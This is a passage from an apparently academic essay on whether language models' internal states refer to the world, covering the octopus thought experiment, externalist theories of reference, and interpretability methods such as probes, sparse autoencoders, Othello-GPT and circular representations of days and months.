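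Liu argues that no general rule could decide when to ground a new sentence, because if the system grounded P, then P, which it had already proved, would become false. But a rule can change the facts that triggered it without any contradiction. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold, and the room then warms up. Finally, Liu argues that grounding can't be algorithmic by treating a system and its fixed grounding rules as one larger closed system and applying the earlier result about finite sets to it. That result fails, so this argument fails too. Liu also overlooks input from outside the system. Steels's robots follow a fixed program, but the categories they form depend on the samples that people put on the table.

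Harnad wrote in 1990 that Gödel's results were largely irrelevant to modelling the mind, and Liu's paper gives no reason to think otherwise. Liu also assumes in the definitions, without argument, that a symbol can get meaning only through G. Someone who agrees with Rapaport that links among symbols are enough for understanding would reject that assumption.

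## Whether language models' internal states refer to the world

Steels's robots could see the samples whose colours they named. A language model trained only on text never sees anything, yet it can answer questions about colours and cities. Its answers mean something to the people who read them, but it is less clear whether any state inside the model refers to a colour or a city, or whether the states only reflect how people use words.

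### How a model gets its vectors

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It gives each token a vector, called an embedding, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model then adjusts each vector in a series of steps based on the surrounding tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector in a text about rivers than in one about loans. It uses the adjusted vectors to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next.

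In training, the model predicts the next token in real texts. A common measure of its error is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 1/8, the error is 3 bits. To reduce the error, an algorithm slightly changes the numbers that control the model's calculations. If p later rises to 1/2, the error falls to 1 bit. The algorithm repeats this over an enormous amount of text without checking whether Warsaw is the capital of Poland. If the texts had contained "Kraków" instead, the model would have learned to predict "Kraków".

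Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. Directions in the vector space can also correspond to relations between words. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues took the vector for "king" from an early network, subtracted the vector for "man", added the one for "woman", and got roughly the vector for "queen".

Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that these vectors, unlike the symbols in older programs, are not arbitrary, because patterns of use have shaped them. But they think the vectors still face a version of Harnad's problem, because a language model seems only to turn one list of numbers into another. The vector grounding problem is to explain how any of these numbers could be about something outside language.

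### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns in the signals. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself, sending whatever the other would probably have sent. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

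Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore change the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus is then a better comparison for a good language model, but the argument rests entirely on our intuition that the octopus doesn't know what it is saying. Williams notes that Bender and Koller were asking whether models understand language, not whether their internal states represent things. These questions are different, since a cell in a frog's eye may represent a fly without understanding anything.

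Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues more directly from intentions. If someone says she is going to the bank, her intention determines whether she means the side of a river or the place where she keeps her money. The paper argues that all words depend on speakers' intentions and other attitudes in this way, and that language models lack the necessary attitudes because text gives them no information about the things words stand for. This last step is doubtful. Someone who has never been to Peru can learn a lot about it from letters, and the paper would need a further argument to show that a model can't get any such information from text. Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, its internal states could still represent things, as the frog's cell may do without any intention to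 communicate.

### Meaning inside the text

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning even without reference. They relied on conceptual-role semantics, according to which we have to examine how a model's internal states are related to decide whether it has meanings. Knowing that it learned from text isn't enough. The view is plausible for a word like "Tuesday", since someone who knows how Tuesday relates to the other days, and to weeks and appointments, knows most of what there is to know about the word.

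Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of relations, and that something must connect one of them to our world. They say words such as "and" and "therefore" may be exceptions, since these don't refer to anything. Piantadosi and Hill could reply, as Block did about people, that conceptual role is only one part of meaning. That reply is reasonable but leaves open whether the model's state for "coconut" is about coconuts.

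Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, thinks there is nothing further to explain and calls referential grounding, the connection of symbols to things in the world, a myth. Following Rapaport, he compares it to putting a real cat in every dictionary next to the word "cat". When someone points and says "this is a cat", the listener connects the word with an inner representation of the animal, which changes as the listener meets more cats. Havlík also borrows Karl Popper's argument that a general word covers more than any single experience could contain. He concludes that pointing can't give a word its meaning, although it helps people coordinate their words with each other and with their surroundings.

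In his view, a word gets its meaning from its relations to everything else in a large enough body of text. The text is large enough when adding sentences wouldn't change what its words mean. Language models use words appropriately without any connection to the world, so he infers that language doesn't need one.

Havlík is right that pointing isn't enough to establish what a word refers to, as Quine's "gavagai" example shows, but it doesn't follow that nothing connects the word "cat" to cats. Someone can still recognise cats after their way of recognising them has changed, and a word can be connected to cats through an inner representation. Havlík's appeal to the success of language models is also weak, because the people who wrote the models' training texts had seen cats. And if Putnam was right that we can swap cats for cherries without changing which sentences are true, we can't determine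 from more text which of them "cat" refers to.

### Reference by inheritance

The history of the text a language model learns from might determine whether its internal states refer to the world. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell them apart. Philosophers called externalists hold that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply this view to language models. They argue that the strings of text a model learns from have "natural histories", which may be enough to connect its words to the world.

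A language model differs from Putnam's ant, whose line in the sand resembled Churchill by accident. A model produces the word "Churchill" because people who had met Churchill, or heard or read about him, wrote about him in its training data.

However, a photocopy of a page about Churchill has the same sort of history. The name on the copy refers to him, but no state of the photocopier does. Kripke thought that names pass from speaker to speaker in a chain, and that each new speaker must intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker they got it from. Whether a language model can intend anything is controversial. So Mandelkern and Linzen may be right about a model's words, but we need something more to show that its internal states refer. An obvious place to look is what the model does with those states.

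### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people often talk past each other about grounding because they use the word for five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation with a thing in the world | "Paris" with the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word with inner records of perception and movement | "Football" with how it feels to kick one |
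| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" with "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding with another's | Asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark |
| Epistemic | A word with stored information | A symptom with entries in a medical database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds connect representations to further representations, which need grounding too. On this view, Harnad's icons don't solve it, since we would still have to explain what makes an icon represent a horse. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

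Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for referential grounding from theories of cause and use. An internal state must carry information about a thing, and selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model is one more link in this chain of communication. Even the order of words can carry information about the world, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", which lists the events in the order they happened. Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. But texts can carry information about what coconuts are like without indicating where one is, so this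 objection doesn't seem fatal.

The second condition is harder to meet. A model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the right token, even if the resulting sentence is false. But developers usually train chatbots further. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question by how truthful, helpful and harmless they are. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well with this network. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this training preserves internal states because they help the model give true answers. On their view, the model then has the function of stating facts, and a false answer is a mistake. They call this their most straightforward argument in a later Brains Blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

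The weak point is that people rank answers by what they believe. If most of them thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, the training would reward the model for saying so. So its function might be to say what these people would accept, rather than what is true. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog's cell stands for flies or for small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that developers use the rankings because they want true answers, and that people's beliefs about capitals are mostly true because the facts shape them. That is a fair answer, but it makes the model more like the coin machine in Panama, whose mistakes depended on what its owners wanted it for. The difficulty would be smaller if the reward didn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a computer runs the model's program to test whether it works.

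They also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text alone may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It developed internal states that track the pieces on the board and affect which moves it predicts. Tracking the board helps predict legal moves, so training would favour such states. This is good evidence that the network represents the structure of the game. But as Haugeland's game with dominoes in baskets shows, very different objects can have the same structure. If people had played Othello with dominoes and recorded their moves in the same notation, the network would have developed the same states. To say that these states are about a board, we would have to add something about where the lists came from.

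Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, objects that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the comparison because they claim only that some of a model's states have content, not that the model understands anything. The bending strip in a thermostat may well represent temperature in this modest sense.

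### Turning the compass

In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much a model could learn about directions and colours from text. They drew small grids out of text characters and marked one position in each with a special character. They gave the model a prompt containing several grids, each with the right word for the marked position, such as "left" or "northeast". The model then had to name positions in new grids, including positions whose names weren't among the examples. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, smaller models couldn't do this, but GPT-3, the largest model in the experiment, could, even when the researchers rotated the grids.

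The rotation tests whether the model has learned how directions are related or only where they usually appear on a map. Suppose we rotate the directions a quarter turn clockwise, so that north is on the right and east is at the bottom. A model that had memorised that east is on the right would misplace it, while one that had learned how the directions are related could work out its new position from a few examples. If we scrambled the directions instead of rotating them, having learned their usual relations wouldn't help.

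The examples in the prompt work like the labels for the ring of twelve symbols. The eight main points of the compass also form a ring, so a model that already had the relations between them would need only two labels, such as north and east, to name all eight.

For colours, the prompt paired names with codes that give the amounts of red, green and blue on a screen (red is 255, 0, 0). GPT-3 then had to give the codes for other colours, and again it did well. Web pages often list these codes, so it could have memorised some of them. Rotating the whole space of colours can guard against this too, because it makes the memorised codes wrong but preserves the relations among the colours.

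The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn much of the structure of space and colour from text, but weaker evidence that the model's states refer to directions or colours, because the grids and codes were also text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt with examples can temporarily give a model a task that concerns the world, and so a standard by which its answers are right or wrong. But in a rotated grid, the examples make "east" the right answer for a position at the bottom, regardless of which direction is really east.

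### What a correspondence needs

Other researchers have found similar structures without giving the model examples. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared three language models' representations of colour words with how similar the colours look to people, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark later read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's internal activity.

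Williams warns that these structures may match the world only because the text does. If people use "turquoise" in much the same contexts as "teal", a model could place the two words close together because it represents how people use them. The colours are also similar, but their similarity might not help explain what the model does.

Williams holds that the match gives the model's states content about colours only if the model exploits it, in Shea's sense. One of Shea's conditions for exploitation is that the system's processing responds to the relations among its states.

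Jack Merullo and colleagues found evidence that language models do respond to such relations. They gave a model the capital of France as an example and asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a vector to its internal state, which changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it made the right city more likely but not the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. So the model seems to use a general relation between countries and capitals, though not reliably.

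Shea also requires the match to help explain the system's success, so we need to know what counts as success for a language model. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about the capital, but right about which word people are most likely to write next. Williams thinks the model's training determines its task, so "Warsaw" is a success if the model has learned only to predict text, but a failure if people have also trained it to give true answers.

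But the task of predicting text doesn't settle what a model's internal states represent. The model might represent countries' real capitals and use them to predict text. For example, to continue a story about someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the true answer and then change it. Or it might rely only on which country names and city names tend to occur together.

Williams proposes an experiment to tell these possibilities apart. Texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to better fit either the real capitals or the most common pairs of names, and see which change improves its performance more.

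In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this. They worked out how two models' internal states varied with the latitude and longitude of cities. Then they shifted the state for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the one that best fitted its real position, and asked the model which country the city was in. Shifting the state away made the answers much less accurate, while shifting it towards the real position improved them only slightly. This suggests that the models were using information about location. But Williams notes that Chen and colleagues didn't compare this with the effect of changing how well the states matched patterns in text. They also judged answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text.

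Even a perfect result in Williams's experiment would not show which particular city a model represents. Like Block's teenager and her duplicate, two models trained on the same text on two identical planets would both pass the test, but each would presumably represent its own planet's Warsaw, because the people who wrote its text were writing about that city. So Williams needs something like the history that Mandelkern and Linzen describe, at least to explain how a model can represent a particular city.

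### Adding pictures and actions

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model would not do better at referring to the world if it learned from pictures as well as text. They imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth, and a network that learns from millions of people's recordings to predict the next five seconds. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a ball and the feel of kicking one, but it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text.

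They make a similar argument about CLIP, a real network that learned to match pictures with their captions. They see no way for this training to give CLIP a function that concerns the world, so they conclude that it fails to refer, while a chatbot trained only on text may succeed. This seems inconsistent. People usually caption a photograph "a cat on a mat" because there is a cat in it, so CLIP's success depends on what its pictures show. If people's imperfect judgments about truth can give a chatbot the function of stating facts, then their imperfect captions can presumably give CLIP the function of recognising cats.

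Their argument about robots is more convincing. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into simple steps, and separate software moves the robot. The language model doesn't learn from whether the robot brings the apple, so the robot's body doesn't affect what the model's states represent.

In 2020, by contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a virtual room. When it looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". It then had to follow instructions such as "pick up a dax", and got a reward if it chose the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's internal states refer to the objects in the room. In their blog post, they add that some recent robots, such as those using Google's Gemini Robotics models, learn from pictures, language and movements together. Training preserves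 some of these models' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully.

This largely avoids the problem with people's rankings, because whether the robot picks up the apple doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Someone still has to decide that picking up the apple is the goal, but that decision doesn't give the robot a symbol for apples.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of such states might not match human concepts. A robot could have a state that responds to anything its gripper can hold, including apples and tennis balls but not melons. An engineer who noticed that the state was active whenever the robot picked up an apple might wrongly label it "apple".

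## How researchers assign meanings to features inside neural networks

The engineer who called the robot's state "apple" had only noticed that it was active when the robot picked up apples. She could have tested that label by handing the robot a tennis ball, or by changing the state and watching what the robot did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs, use both kinds of test on language models.

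Researchers start by recording activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes a text. In a language model, they can record the vector for each token after any layer, or processing step. They then look for a feature, a pattern in the activations that may stand for something. A feature is often a direction in the vector space, and the further a vector extends in that direction, the more active the feature is. Researchers look at texts that make the feature active, name it after what those texts have in common, and then change its activity to see what happens to the output.

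| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Record activations | Form alone |
| Find a feature with a sparse autoencoder | Form alone |
| Find a feature with a probe | Activations paired with labelled inputs |
| See which inputs make the feature active | Inputs that people can understand |
| Name the feature | Those inputs, and what the researcher already knows |
| Change the feature and watch the output | Effects that people can understand |

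### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train separately from the network. Suppose they want to know if a network's activations carry information about whether a film review is favourable. They run thousands of reviews through the network, label each set of activations "favourable" or "unfavourable", and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results for each label, and picks the label with the highest total. A nonlinear probe adds another calculation, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

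Researchers choose a label before they train a probe, so they can find only features they have thought to label. A probe can also detect information that the network doesn't use, just as experimenters could read the position of a locust's wings from nerve signals that the locust didn't need.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few of the directions in a large dictionary:

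x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b.

Each d is a direction, each z is the activity of the corresponding feature, and b is a fixed vector. In the standard version, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe it, training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty,

λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where a larger λ discourages activity more strongly. Suppose the vectors have just two numbers and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild (3, 4) by giving (1, 0) an activity of 3 and (0, 1) an activity of 4, at a cost of 7λ. It could also give (0.6, 0.8) an activity of 5, which costs only 5λ, so training favours the solution with one active feature.

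The method assumes that a network represents far more things than there are numbers in its vectors, but only a few at a time. Researchers hope that the dictionary will contain the directions the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations, which they made by combining about 20 directions at a time from a known set of 3,200. In a realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well even when it has found few of the directions used to make them.

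### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of probes to find a neural network's internal representation of the world. The researchers trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Players flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. Othello-GPT received only the list of squares played (such as "D6") and learned to predict a legal next move.

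The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They could label the activations because the board can be computed from the moves and the rules. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. At the same layer of a network with random weights, such a probe misclassified 26.2%, so training the network had made far more of the board available to the probe.

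Li and colleagues also plotted a point for each square using the weights of its probe, and joined the points for neighbouring squares. For the trained network, the result looked somewhat like the grid of the board. However, the researchers had trained the probes on the board's labels, so the plot is not direct evidence that the network itself lays out the squares this way. The random network also produced a grid, though a jumbled one.

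The interventions are much better evidence. The researchers altered the activations until the probe's answer for one square changed, for example from white to black. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked at least as well for boards that can't occur in a real game, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network was therefore choosing its moves using something that matched the board.

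Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe can read the board from the network if the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy was about 75% with the labels "black" and "white", and rose to as much as 99.6% with the new ones. Converting "mine" to "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine the two facts because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Li and colleagues had used the black and white labels, and because their linear probes did badly, they thought that the network encoded the board in a complicated way.

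With the new labels, the researchers could change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer, and the predictions then averaged 0.10 errors. But the older, more complicated edits had worked almost as well. So a successful intervention shows that researchers have found something the network uses, but not that their description of it is the best one.

The board representation also doesn't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where the probes could recover the whole board. They suggest it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty.

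A list of moves does not determine a board by itself, because the board also depends on the rules. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses variants of Othello in which the same moves lead to different boards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as ideally a homomorphism, but Othello played with dominoes would fit that description equally well.

### Seven days in a ring

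Researchers found Othello-GPT's board representation using probes trained on labeled board states. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for shapes without labels. They grouped similar directions the autoencoders had learned, then plotted the part of the activations that each group could reconstruct. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group produced a ring of seven clusters, one for each day of the week in calendar order, and another produced a ring of months.

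The researchers also scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2, using only the groups' statistics, to find shapes that didn't break down into simpler parts. The rings for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, though not necessarily in that order. So form alone could have drawn attention to the rings, but the researchers knew the rings were about time because they could see which word had produced each point. Without the words, they would have been in the same position as the engineer with her ring of twelve symbols, since seven clusters might equally have stood for the musical notes A to G.

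Engels and colleagues gave models 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also represented the days in a ring but answered only 8 correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a network can evidently have the right structure without being able to calculate with it.

For the two better models, the researchers trained a probe to place each day on a circle. If the days are numbered k = 0 to 6, day k belongs at the point

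(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Engels and colleagues then moved the point representing the day in the question to another day's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the models' preferences among answers almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a question about the other day. They concluded that the circle was "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

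The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that later layers can get the day from its place on the circle, but they might treat the seven places as seven arbitrary labels. The cricket's two firing rates also had a structure that matched the world, yet the cricket used only the difference between on and off.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the calculation itself in a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, since August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. It has rings for days and months, but it doesn't find the answer by going halfway round the ring.

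The researchers established this by patching, which means copying part of the activations from one prompt into another. When they copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100 as correct. It could give either 3 or 15 for questions whose answer was March, but these would have been the same position if it had been moving round a ring of twelve months.

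The model used circles to add, but they were circles for decimal numbers. One repeated every ten numbers, so it tracked the last digit, and another repeated every two, so it distinguished odd from even. Just 28 units in one layer did much of the computation for numbers, days, months and hours. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The circle of months or days for the answer appeared only some layers later. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

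There is also some doubt about whether the points between the days on the ring mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the point for Monday towards Sunday, and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday, as if the ring represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) gives this idea some support, reporting that distances along such curves in the activations match distances between the outputs they produce.

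In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found that the match is smooth only for changes to activations close to the output. When they moved the activations round the ring in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Clock times shifted the point for a day by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as much.

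Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the point for Wednesday halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than about a minute. A change of the same size in a different direction, found by comparing late times with early ones, moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model represented the time of day in a different direction from the one the picture suggested.

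The gaps between days on the ring don't seem to represent uncertainty either. When a sentence said that a flight usually left on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the point moved towards the centre of the ring instead of towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They point out that days come in whole units, so a ring of colours might behave differently, and that the names of the days in the output account for part of the pattern. But their results fit well with those of Feucht and colleagues. Researchers can recognise the subject from the order of the days in the ring, but the model may not use that order to count days.

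### Names that fit untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder for a language model can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually get another language model to name them. Korznikov and colleagues tested this process on autoencoders with 73,728 features they had trained on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 randomly chosen features after reading up to 15 passages that strongly activated it. A separate copy of GPT-4o-mini then read 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and used the description to guess which ones did.

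For one of the better autoencoders, the guesses were right about 90% of the time. In the other cases, the description misled the guesser or failed to help it. That doesn't mean a tenth of the descriptions were wrong, because a good description may still leave some cases in doubt.

The researchers then trained a partly random version, in which every direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The guesses were still right 87% of the time. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the 37-degree limit left plenty of room to learn, which makes the result less damaging than it sounds. Training could also freely adjust when each feature became active, which is what the names describe. When the researchers instead fixed at random the part that controls this, apart from a threshold, only about 30% of features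 scored above 70%.

The partly random version also did well when the researchers changed its features. For example, they tried to make Gemma place Paris in Japan, without changing its answer about what language people speak there, by copying some of the features for Tokyo. On a scale that rewards both changing the target fact and preserving the others, the partly random version scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72. An algorithm had learned which features to copy. With so many available, a useful combination may exist even if the individual features don't correspond to anything the network uses.

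In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, some trained on text and others with random parameters. In many cases, particularly with the larger models, the names of features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones.

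Even a random network turns the same word into the same numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active whenever "Monday" appears, and a language model can then name it correctly. When Heap and colleagues gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell nearly to chance. They also found that features in random networks usually responded to one word or a few, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words.

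The names often described the inputs accurately, but they didn't show that the networks had learned anything. A researcher who calls a feature "deadlines" may be repeating the mistake McDermott's programmers made with UNDERSTAND, if the name records only which words activate the feature. Both sets of results are good reasons to compare any score with one from a random network, as Li and colleagues did with their probes.

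Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a feature's correlation with inputs doesn't solve the disjunction problem. A feature for dogs may also be active for horses in poor light, and the correlation doesn't settle whether it means "dog" or "dog or horse in poor light". Landau and Keren ask researchers to identify which states have content, what those states do in the network, and how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Interventions can show what a state does, but not what the network's task is.

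Landau and Keren also discuss Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person, created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. On Shea's theory, Swampman's states would have no settled content until he began to learn from his surroundings. An untrained network is in a similar position, so on this theory its feature for "Monday" represents nothing, even if the name fits well.

They mainly argue against the Platonic representation hypothesis, on the grounds that similar patterns in two networks don't establish what either network represents. They cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance matches, which become more common as networks grow, and found that many of the reported similarities disappeared.

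### Reasoning in plain English

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, often called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. These steps are easy to read, but they may not accurately describe the model's calculations. If Llama-3.1-8B answered "February" and then explained that it had counted forward from August, we would understand the explanation, but it wouldn't describe the addition that Feucht and colleagues found.

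*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025) reports an experiment on whether intermediate steps have to make sense to help a model solve problems. The researchers trained models from scratch on problems with known solutions. Some models saw only the solutions, while others also saw the steps taken by a formal solver, a program that follows exact rules. Those rules let the researchers check whether each step was valid. A third group saw corrupted steps that had nothing to do with the problem. If the problem was a maze, for example, the steps might describe a search through a different maze.

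The models trained on correct steps did much better than those trained only on solutions, but they sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution. The models trained on corrupted steps did about as well overall as those trained on correct ones, and better on problems unlike those in their training. So the steps can't have helped only by describing a valid route to the solution. Perhaps writing steps gives a model more opportunity to calculate, whatever the steps contain, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

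The experiment shows that good answers are weak evidence that the steps before them are sound or relevant. It does not show that all written reasoning is irrelevant to the answer, because these models were trained only on a narrow kind of problem. A chatbot has learned from an enormous amount of ordinary language and may make more use of the content of its own sentences.

*Position* (2025) criticises researchers for treating these steps as human-like thoughts. It notes that some have used the length of the text to measure a problem's difficulty or the model's effort, and that making the steps "interpretable" has mostly meant making them resemble English. A reader can test whether a particular step matters by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly, as researchers do with features. If changing a train's departure from nine to ten in one step makes the predicted arrival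 an hour later, the model is probably using that step in roughly the way its words suggest.
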